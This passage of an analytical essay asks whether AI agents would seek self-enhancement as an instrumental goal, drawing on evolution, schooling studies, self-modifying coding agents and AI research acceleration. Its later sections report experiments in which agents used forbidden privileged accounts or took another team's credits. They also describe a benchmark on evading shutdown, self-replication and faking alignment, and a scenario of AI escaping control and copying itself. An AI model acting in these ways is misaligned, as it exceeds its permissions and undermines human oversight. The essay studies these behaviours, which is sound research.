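Human brains grew under the same process that left other brains small, and in both cases the returns to intelligence were in offspring. People who dismiss the rarity of large brains as evidence sometimes still rely on the human brain. Yudkowsky, for example, argues from the growth of hominin brains that extra intelligence can bring high returns. If results measured in offspring are a poor guide to what an AI system should do, then the growth of human brains is also a poor guide.

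Some of the pressures that enlarged human brains may have had little to do with solving problems. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in offspring. Yudkowsky says we should lower our estimate of the returns to intelligence to the extent that this happened. A machine working out how proteins fold doesn't get a disproportionate reward for being slightly better at it.

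The calculation can be extended to show what happens if someone discounts only the evidence they dislike. Suppose the growth of human brains has a probability of 0.5 under A. Under B, let it be 0.5 if pressures peculiar to selection were responsible for the growth, and 0.2 if they weren't. These numbers are as illustrative as the earlier ones. If we start from even odds and treat the two observations as independent, the results are:

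| Chance that something peculiar to selection explains the rarity of large brains | Chance that something peculiar to selection explains the growth of human brains | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 20% | 80% | 35% |

Someone who discounts both observations equally ends up with a view close to their original one. Large changes of view come from discounting one observation much more than the other, which can be reasonable but needs an argument.

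Yudkowsky expects that a problem natural selection could solve will usually be no harder for engineers, because they can imagine a whole design and work backwards from a goal. But some problems that engineers can solve, such as making a wheel, are harder for selection. Selection's successes are therefore better evidence about what engineers can do than its failures are.

This is a good reason to treat the two observations differently when we ask what engineers can build. He admits that the difficulties might be spread differently for engineers, who could conceivably take 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match modern humans, though he would be astonished if they did. The reason is weaker when we ask what an agent should want. The evolution of the human brain shows that a much more intelligent mind is possible, but not that a particular agent would gain from having one.

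### We could only have evolved where intelligence did

The human case also calls for caution because of what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. They compare two possibilities: intelligence like ours might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, every species intelligent enough to wonder about this will find itself on a planet where intelligence evolved. The fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't obviously favour one possibility over the other.

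How much the evolutionary record should change our minds depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. In one illustration, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms without knowing its number. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists, so heads and tails are still equally likely. If you add the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours the possibility with more people, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, you should now be about 99 per cent sure of heads, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails. With the self-indication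 assumption added, heads and tails are now equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because far more observers like us would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will object to settling an empirical question while barely looking at the evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the details of evolutionary history matter much more.

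Two of those details are useful here. Octopuses, crows and elephants all have impressive memories and use tools, but none of them had to be clever for humans to exist. The last ancestor that we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Selection has therefore reached a fairly high level of intelligence more than once, and an observation selection effect can't easily explain that away. (The brains of crows or octopuses might still work in a way that can't develop much further, as a chess program can beat people at chess without being a step towards doing anything else.)

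The timing of evolutionary steps is also evidence of how improbable they were. A burglar who has one hour to open several locks, each of which would normally take much longer, will rarely succeed. The few who do will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if some locks are much harder than others. If the evolution of human intelligence included several very improbable steps, we should likewise expect them to be roughly evenly spaced over billions of years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was probably at most one such step in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. So the growth of hominin brains probably didn't require a long series of improbable steps.

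Both details support the objection by making it less likely that great intelligence is rare only because selection could hardly ever reach it. But the absence of a second species as intelligent as ours is not very informative. The first species with advanced technology may take over the way of life that another would need, and Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids. An intelligent species would then usually be alone even if intelligence like its own evolved quite easily.

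Their argument is about how hard intelligence is to evolve, whereas Hypotheses A and B are about whether more intelligence helps a planner achieve its goals. These questions can have different answers, since a trait can evolve easily and still be useless for a particular goal. The observation selection effect matters to the likelihood calculation mainly because it changes the probability we should assign to the limits on selection being binding.

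### Evolved drives and evolved restraint

People also dispute whether AI systems will have the selfish drives that evolution gave to animals. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that they will, because competition between companies will subject AI systems to natural selection. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three, and that the most selfish and power-seeking of them will outcompete the rest.

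In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are too weak to support his conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Selfishness is common among wild animals because selection there is blind. When people choose which variants to keep, the result depends on what they want, and an army, for example, might select for viciousness.

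This reply may weaken the objection from evolution. Blind selection gave birds both an urge to stay alive and brains no bigger than they could sustain. If an AI system won't inherit the urge because it has no such history, we can't assume that it will inherit the restraint on brain size in some form. It might still acquire either one, for example because its developers wanted it to or because the system worked out that it would be useful.

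Boudry and Friederich avoid this mistake because they deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper. Boudry discusses it in his own essay for Human Progress, arguing that people who expect machines to seek survival, resources and greater capability are projecting the motives of evolved creatures onto them. Projection may explain why the idea comes so naturally to us, but it doesn't refute the idea. As Boudry acknowledges, the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't rely on natural selection.

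His point about goals is stronger. He thinks developers should give AI systems only conditional, temporary goals, such as doing a task while they are running and subject to further instructions. An agent with such a goal has a short horizon, so it has less reason to work on slow improvements to itself. He also notes that no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. But a chess program compares only moves on a board, so it never considers being switched off or upgraded. It is an example of a very capable system with no reason to enhance itself, but we can't infer much from it about agents that can include changes to themselves in their plans.

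### What plays the part of selection in AI

In AI development, the training process, developers' choices and the agent's own plans all resemble natural selection to some degree. The evolutionary record is a better guide to some of these than to others.

Training is the process most like natural selection. It adjusts a model's weights to improve the score on the current examples, and it has no general way to accept a worse score now for the sake of an ability that might be useful later. The closest parallel to a brain that uses a lot of energy arises when developers penalise long reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time, so developers sometimes reduce the model's reward slightly for each one.

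Suppose a model earns 1 point for each correct answer and loses 0.0001 points for each token of reasoning. If it starts checking its work, it uses 1,500 more tokens per question and its accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent. On average, it gains 0.10 points per question from checking and loses 0.15, so training will tend to remove the habit. These are the same figures as for the seed-hiding bird with the better memory, whose ability disappears for the same reason. If the developer halves the penalty, the loss falls to 0.075 and training will tend to keep the habit.

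The parallel isn't perfect. The bird has to feed its extra brain tissue all year, even when it isn't looking for seeds, but a model can learn to reason briefly about easy questions and at length about hard ones. The developer also chose the penalty and can change it, while nobody controls how hard food is to find in a wood. Still, the parallel shows how an AI system could acquire something like an animal's restraint without planning to. If the developer then uses the model for work in which mistakes are very serious, it may reason too little, much as an animal may be badly adapted to a place its ancestors never lived in.

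AI development is more like breeding than natural selection, because developers decide what to build, keep and release. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Developers can fund years of work on a method that is useless until it is finished. They can also copy a competitor's good idea, so an improvement that appears once can spread to many unrelated systems, whereas most animals inherit genes only from their parents. But breeders don't always get what they want. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that unexpectedly turned poisonous, and developers understand the inner workings of their models about as poorly as traditional breeders understood genes.

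The rarity of large brains in the wild is weak evidence about what developers will choose. Their choices depend on what customers, governments and the developers themselves reward. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers cared about safety. Competition between AI companies could favour very capable models in the same way, or it could favour small, cheap ones if most customers have simple tasks.

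The agent's own plans are the least like selection. The evolutionary record is relevant to them only to the extent that the agent faces similar downsides and similarly diminishing returns, and the agent may have much better evidence about both. It only has to decide whether enhancement is worthwhile for itself, not for most agents. If it can try an upgrade on a sample of its own tasks and measure the result, it has little need for evidence from animal evolution. An agent that can't run such a test has more reason to rely on general patterns, including the evolutionary one.

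These processes also affect one another. Training shapes how an agent plans, so if training penalised long reasoning, the agent may be reluctant to spend time considering whether to improve itself. But unlike a bird, an agent that can reason about its own habits might notice this reluctance and correct for it.

AI systems could also come under blind selection in a more literal sense. Boudry and Friederich warn that they might escape human control and copy themselves, as domestic animals sometimes go feral. If the copies varied and competed for computing time, those that made the most copies with the least computing would spread, and an ability that used a lot of computing without helping with copying would tend to disappear. The evolutionary record would then be a much better guide than it is now. But Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems intelligent enough to escape might instead plan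 their own development according to explicit criteria.

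## What people and AI systems do when they can improve their own abilities

Animal brains are at best indirect evidence about agents that plan. People plan, as do current AI agents to some extent, and both now have ways to improve their own abilities. Whether and how they use them is more directly relevant to Bostrom's thesis.

Even if an improvement benefits an agent, the agent might not seek it unprompted. A child whose parents make her learn to read will benefit from reading for the rest of her life, but we can't infer from her parents' decision that she wanted to learn.

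### What schooling does for intelligence

Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people who had more schooling with people who had less would exaggerate the effect of schooling on intelligence. Researchers have instead looked for cases where something other than ability decided how long a child stayed in school.

Norway provided one. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times, more or less at random. Young men later took an intelligence test at 19, when they entered military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of more than 100,000 of them, which estimated that an extra year of school raised IQ by 3.7 points on average. (On most IQ scales the average is 100, and about two thirds of people score within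 15 points of it.)

In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, it covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives its results for three kinds of study:

| What the researchers estimated | Gain in IQ points |
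|---|---|
| The effect of starting school a year earlier, using birthdays close to the cut-off date | 5.23 |
| The effect of an extra year of basic education | 2.06 |
| The effect of an extra year of higher education | 1.20 |

The gains get smaller at later stages, as they would if returns diminished. But the methods differ too, so we can't tell how much of the fall is real. The figure for higher education is especially doubtful, because those studies compare students with non-students who had similar test scores beforehand. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110 and only one goes to university. People who go to university tend to be more able, so the student's 110 is more likely to understate her ability. She will probably do better on a second test even if university adds nothing to her intelligence. *A formal model* argues that the estimate shrinks once we allow for this.

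*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic differences between people and found that schooling and intelligence each raise the other. An extra year of schooling raised intelligence by about 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points. The effect of intelligence on schooling was similar in size. Greater ability therefore seems to lead people to invest more in their abilities, though partly because schools and universities select able students.

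This is fairly good evidence that investing in cognition raises test scores, though higher scores might reflect particular skills more than general ability. It is poor evidence about motives. The Norwegian study is convincing because the government, not the pupils, decided who got the extra years of school, but that also means it can't show what the pupils would have chosen. Students do choose to go to university, but the evidence of a gain in intelligence is weakest there, and many go mainly for the qualification.

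### The price people put on mental effort

People also stop improving their abilities. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* notes that fewer than 40 per cent of adults in the United States are likely to graduate from college in their lifetimes, and fewer still will take a more advanced degree, even though graduates tend to be better off. Many of the others couldn't afford to go or didn't get in, so they didn't freely choose to stop learning. But people often do make that choice on a smaller scale, as when someone who needs a single will pays a solicitor instead of studying law. This fits Bostrom's point that an agent with good advisers may need less knowledge of its own.

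Another reason to stop is that hard thinking is unpleasant. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured how much money people would give up to avoid it. Participants did a memory task called the N-back, in which they saw letters one at a time and decided whether each matched the letter N places earlier. The 1-back is easy and the 4-back is very hard.

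After practising, 25 young adults and 25 older ones chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less, starting at $1. After the first choice, the offer for the 1-back rose by 50 cents if the participant had chosen the harder level and fell by the same amount if she had chosen the 1-back. Each later change was half the size of the one before, so six choices were enough to find the offer at which she had no preference. Each participant then had to carry out one of her choices, selected at random, for the money.

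Young adults valued $2 for the 4-back about as much as 98 cents for the 1-back, so they needed an extra $1.02 to do the harder task. Older adults, aged 63 to 88, needed an extra $1.60. Fear of failure doesn't seem to explain the result, because participants were paid for keeping up their effort rather than for correct answers, and they still found harder levels less attractive after the researchers allowed for accuracy and speed. Individual choices varied enormously, from some people who always took the easy task to at least one who always took the harder task.

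The effort in this experiment brought no lasting benefit, so the prices are for using an ability, not improving it. The age difference therefore can't be explained by Ben-Porath's model, in which older people invest less because they have less time left to benefit. When effort does improve an ability, older people may invest less both for that reason and for whatever reason caused the age difference here.

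Later work gives the age difference some support, but not much. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a meta-analysis, found no significant effect of age on general willingness to make an effort. It found some sign of an effect for mental effort, but based on very few studies. *Make it worth it* used a similar procedure with adolescents, who chose between learning four words for 2 euros and learning two words for less money. Learning words is closer to self-improvement, and willingness to do it was almost unrelated to age. Earlier experiments had shown that people resist tasks with heavy demands on working memory, but not which of those demands they mind most, so *Wagers for work* tried to separate the components of mental effort.

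There is no obvious reason for an AI system to share this dislike, although a training penalty for long reasoning could produce something similar. Human reluctance is therefore a poor guide to how much effort an AI system would put into improving itself, even though people are planners.

### A coding agent that rewrites its own code

Some AI systems are designed to improve themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile, and Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

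They started with a simple agent. It consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and scaffolding with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only show or replace a whole file at a time. The agent could rewrite its scaffolding but not the model's weights, so it avoided the side effects of fine-tuning. Each round had four steps:

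1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read a record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent wrote that improvement into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent ran and could still edit code, it went into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

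The choice of parent favoured agents that scored well and had few offspring. The chance of picking an agent was proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its offspring that could still edit code. An agent that solved half the tasks and had no offspring had a weight of 0.5. With four offspring, its weight fell to 0.1. An agent that solved only 20 per cent and had no offspring had a weight of about 0.05, so the system still returned to weak agents occasionally.

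Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists mostly of smaller exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on Polyglot. The Polyglot result overstates the improvement, because it comes from a sample of 50 tasks that the system also used to compare agents, and the top scorer on a small sample usually owes some of its score to luck. On the full set of tasks, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

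The changes were ordinary engineering. The agent became able to view selected lines of a file and replace one piece of text without rewriting the text around it. It also began to make several attempts at a problem and use a model to pick the best.

Some of these changes worked well with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffolding scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved scaffolding 59.5 per cent. But the scaffolding that had evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the Polyglot scores of the two Claude models by little more than one percentage point each. Zhang and colleagues treat both results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, though the second seems to be weak evidence. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

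### What self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system, to find out which parts mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

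When the starting agent wrote every change, the agents under development got better at programming but the agent doing the developing did not. This version still made 19 of the full system's 30 points of progress on SWE-bench. Only the other 11 points depended on improved agents making the later improvements, which is the part that people usually have in mind when they talk about self-improvement. The table has one score for each reduced version, so the exact split may owe something to chance. (Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3.)

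A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version in which the starting agent wrote every change cost about $10,000. The first 19 points of improvement therefore cost about $530 each, and the next 11 cost about $1,100 each.

Whether the whole run was worth $22,000 depends on how many problems the agent has left to attempt. If each solved problem is worth $10 and the new agent costs no more to run, the extra 30 solutions per hundred problems pay for the upgrade after about 7,300 problems. The upgrade would not be worth its cost if the agent had only a thousand problems left.

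### Foresight and selection in one system

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses foresight, unlike mutation, because o1 reads about a failure and predicts which change would help. But the predictions were unreliable, since only about half of the new agents in the full system could still edit code properly. The tests removed the rest, much as selection removes harmful mutations.

The archive has no close parallel in either process. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent but led to something better. This resembles crossing a fitness valley, except that a weak program in an archive doesn't dwindle as a less fit variant in a population does. It takes up a little storage and remains available for the system to pick later. The system kept the weaker versions without anyone predicting that they would be useful, which a planner would have had to do before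 developing them.

The two versions without an open-ended archive show why the archive matters. One always built on the highest-scoring agent, so it could never build on a change that temporarily lowered the score. The other always built on the latest working agent, so it couldn't return to an earlier one after a bad change.

The agent couldn't change the researchers' rules for picking parents and keeping offspring. Later projects have tried other approaches. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit its procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a poor score can therefore still count as promising if its descendants do well. The same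 survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a problem.

These systems show that self-improvement can be worthwhile, but they aren't evidence of an instrumental motive. Zhang and colleagues told the agent to improve its code, chose the test and paid for the computing. The agent had no other way to use the $22,000, and we don't know what it would have done with the money if it had been given a choice.

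### How much AI speeds up AI research

Changes to scaffolding are a small part of AI development, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their own models contribute to the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote snippets of code to agents that write and edit code themselves, sometimes whole files at a time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a report by Favaro and Clark that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

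OpenAI has published a chart of its own researchers' AI use, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog (Willison, 2026). The median researcher's daily use cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 by late August. If we count added tools as cognitive enhancement, this is a good example of planners spending heavily on it to achieve another goal, though the planners here are people, not the AI system.

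More code and more spending don't necessarily mean more progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to compare how much people and AI agents achieve for the same money. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 successive improvements, training had become 33 times faster. According to the news site The Decoder, METR's very uncertain estimate is that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. A model that spent the full amount would have needed to make training about 4 per cent faster to match the human rate, but the models have made only small contributions so far.

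Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such contributions could make progress accelerate by itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

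r × p × k > 1

where each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another:

- r measures how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1.
- p measures how much research effort effectively increases when AI systems become more capable.
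- k measures how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve. The estimate is about 6.5, on a scale where capability is the exponential of a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

The condition therefore holds if p is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that the gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Multiplying 6.5 by 0.09 gives about 0.6, which is below the required 1, so the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

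These numbers could easily be wrong. Workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up range from 1.4 times to about 4 times, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending. In METR (2026), a research note from July, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also describes bottlenecks that could stop such an acceleration early, such as one part of training staying slow while AI systems become much better at speeding up another.

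Self-improvement can be worthwhile even if the 15 per cent threshold isn't reached, because an upgrade can justify the resources it takes without making the next one easier. Learning to type, for example, is useful even to people who never invent a better keyboard. So the estimate matters a great deal for how fast AI might progress, but much less for whether a particular agent has a reason to improve itself.

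### Whether AI agents pursue instrumental goals

To learn about motives, researchers need to watch agents that have some other task and could do it without acquiring anything. Several groups have tried this, or something close to it.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests saved versions of the language model OLMo-3 on InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in 2025. The benchmark has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. A second model scores each answer between 0 and 1, and the "instrumental rate" is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

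This rate is weak evidence for our purposes. A model can write about evading shutdown because the question resembles a science fiction story. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* accepts that such answers don't establish that the model has an internal goal. Also, none of the six categories is cognitive enhancement, although hacking and copying could give a model more computing power.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) recorded what agents did rather than what they wrote. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks in a simulated computer system. In one, the agent had a deadline to submit a training job that needed graphics processors. It could use its assigned account and request a higher quota or priority, or break the rules by using a more privileged account. In another, a cloud service was running out of budget, and the agent could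 take credits from a different team without approval. The prompts stated the task without suggesting the shortcut.

Each job came in eight versions so the researchers could change one thing at a time. In some versions, the instructions permitted the shortcut. In one of these, the shortcut was also useless, so the researchers could test whether the agent took it because it helped or merely because it was available. In other versions, the stakes were higher, the agent was told that someone was watching, or the official route was blocked.

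The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases. They took the shortcut in 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. Agents took the shortcut more often when they couldn't finish the job without it, which is some evidence of means-end behaviour.

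The low overall rate doesn't show that agents are indifferent to resources. Most versions of the test counted only forbidden shortcuts, not requests for more computing time through the proper channel. The computing time was for the user's job, and nothing on offer would have made the agents better at learning or deciding.

An agent that picks up anything resembling a resource may look as though it is pursuing an instrumental goal when it is only following a habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in small grid worlds. The agent reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but it did slightly worse in a grid that contained a useless key than in an otherwise identical grid without one. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

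Observing agents that have no task doesn't show whether they would improve themselves as a means to other goals. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave agents a memory and a way to message an operator, but nothing to do. They started projects, investigated their own workings or wrote philosophy. Even if investigating themselves was a first step towards self-improvement, the motive couldn't have been instrumental, because these agents had no other goal for it to serve.

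### When agents could build a tool

The experiment closest to a real choice about enhancement is a game in which agents choose whether to build a tool. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) gave agents between nine and eleven locked doors and a limited number of actions. Examining a door uses one action and produces a key to a random door and a fragment of some type. One particular pair of fragment types combines into a machine that produces the key to any door it is used on.

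An agent can win without the machine, but the last few keys take a long time to find. With ten doors and one key missing, each examination has a one in ten chance of finding it, so the search takes ten actions on average, compared with one using the machine. With five keys missing, the search takes about 23 actions on average and the machine takes five, so finding out how to build the machine is worthwhile if it takes no more than about 18 actions. An agent facing ten doors is allowed 47 actions, and winning without the machine takes about 39 on average, so it is possible but risky.

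The researchers split the chance of success into parts:

success = C × R × E + G

C is the chance that the agent ever holds the right fragments, R is the chance that it then builds the machine, E is the chance that it wins after building it, and G is the chance that it wins without building it.

Larger models generally won more often and were better at finding the fragments and using the machine, but they were less likely to build the machine when they had the parts. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger Qwen models built it less often than smaller ones. In a second experiment, Qwen models had to do long division and could try a set of unlabelled tools, one of which gave the answer. Larger models again tended to be worse at discovering the useful tool.

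The evidence does not show that more capable agents care less about enhancement. A model that can already do long division has less to gain from a calculator. It may have been right not to look for one, or it may have overlooked a tool that would have helped. The door game can in principle distinguish these explanations, because the researchers can calculate when building is the better policy. But the build rates combine nine versions of the game, and building may not be the better policy in all of them.

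### An experiment that would put a price on enhancement

None of these experiments gives an agent a task, a budget and the option to upgrade its own abilities at a known price, then varies the price to see when the agent buys the upgrade. The door game comes closest, but its agents have to discover that the machine exists, so they may fail to build it for reasons unrelated to price.

A better test would be fairly simple to run. An agent could have 100 units of computing, with each attempt at a problem using one unit and succeeding 40 per cent of the time. For 10 units, it could switch to a better model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Its only instruction would be to solve as many problems as possible. Other agents would get the same offer with only 20 units to spend:

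| Budget | Expected solutions without the upgrade | Expected solutions with the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 40 | 90 × 0.6 = 54 |
| 20 units | 8 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |

An agent that treats the upgrade as a means to its goal should buy it only with the larger budget. In this example the highest price worth paying is always a third of the budget, so the researchers could also raise the price and check whether the agent stops buying at about that point.

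The test would need several controls. Some agents should be offered an upgrade that sounds just as impressive but doesn't work, along with free trial results that show this. If they buy it anyway, they are probably responding to the word "upgrade", much as the agent in the grid world responded to a useless key. Others should be able to spend the same units on something else, such as better data about the problems. The researchers should also assign the working upgrade to some agents at random, as the Norwegian reform in effect did with schooling, to measure its value without relying on the agents that chose it.

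Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, so the researchers would then have to repeat the test with very different tasks, including some where greater ability hardly helps. If agents chose the upgrade for most tasks when it was worth what they had to give up for it, and refused it when it wasn't, that would be good evidence that they value enhancement as a means. If they chose it just as often for a task like keeping one room at 20 degrees, a trained habit would more likely explain the choice.
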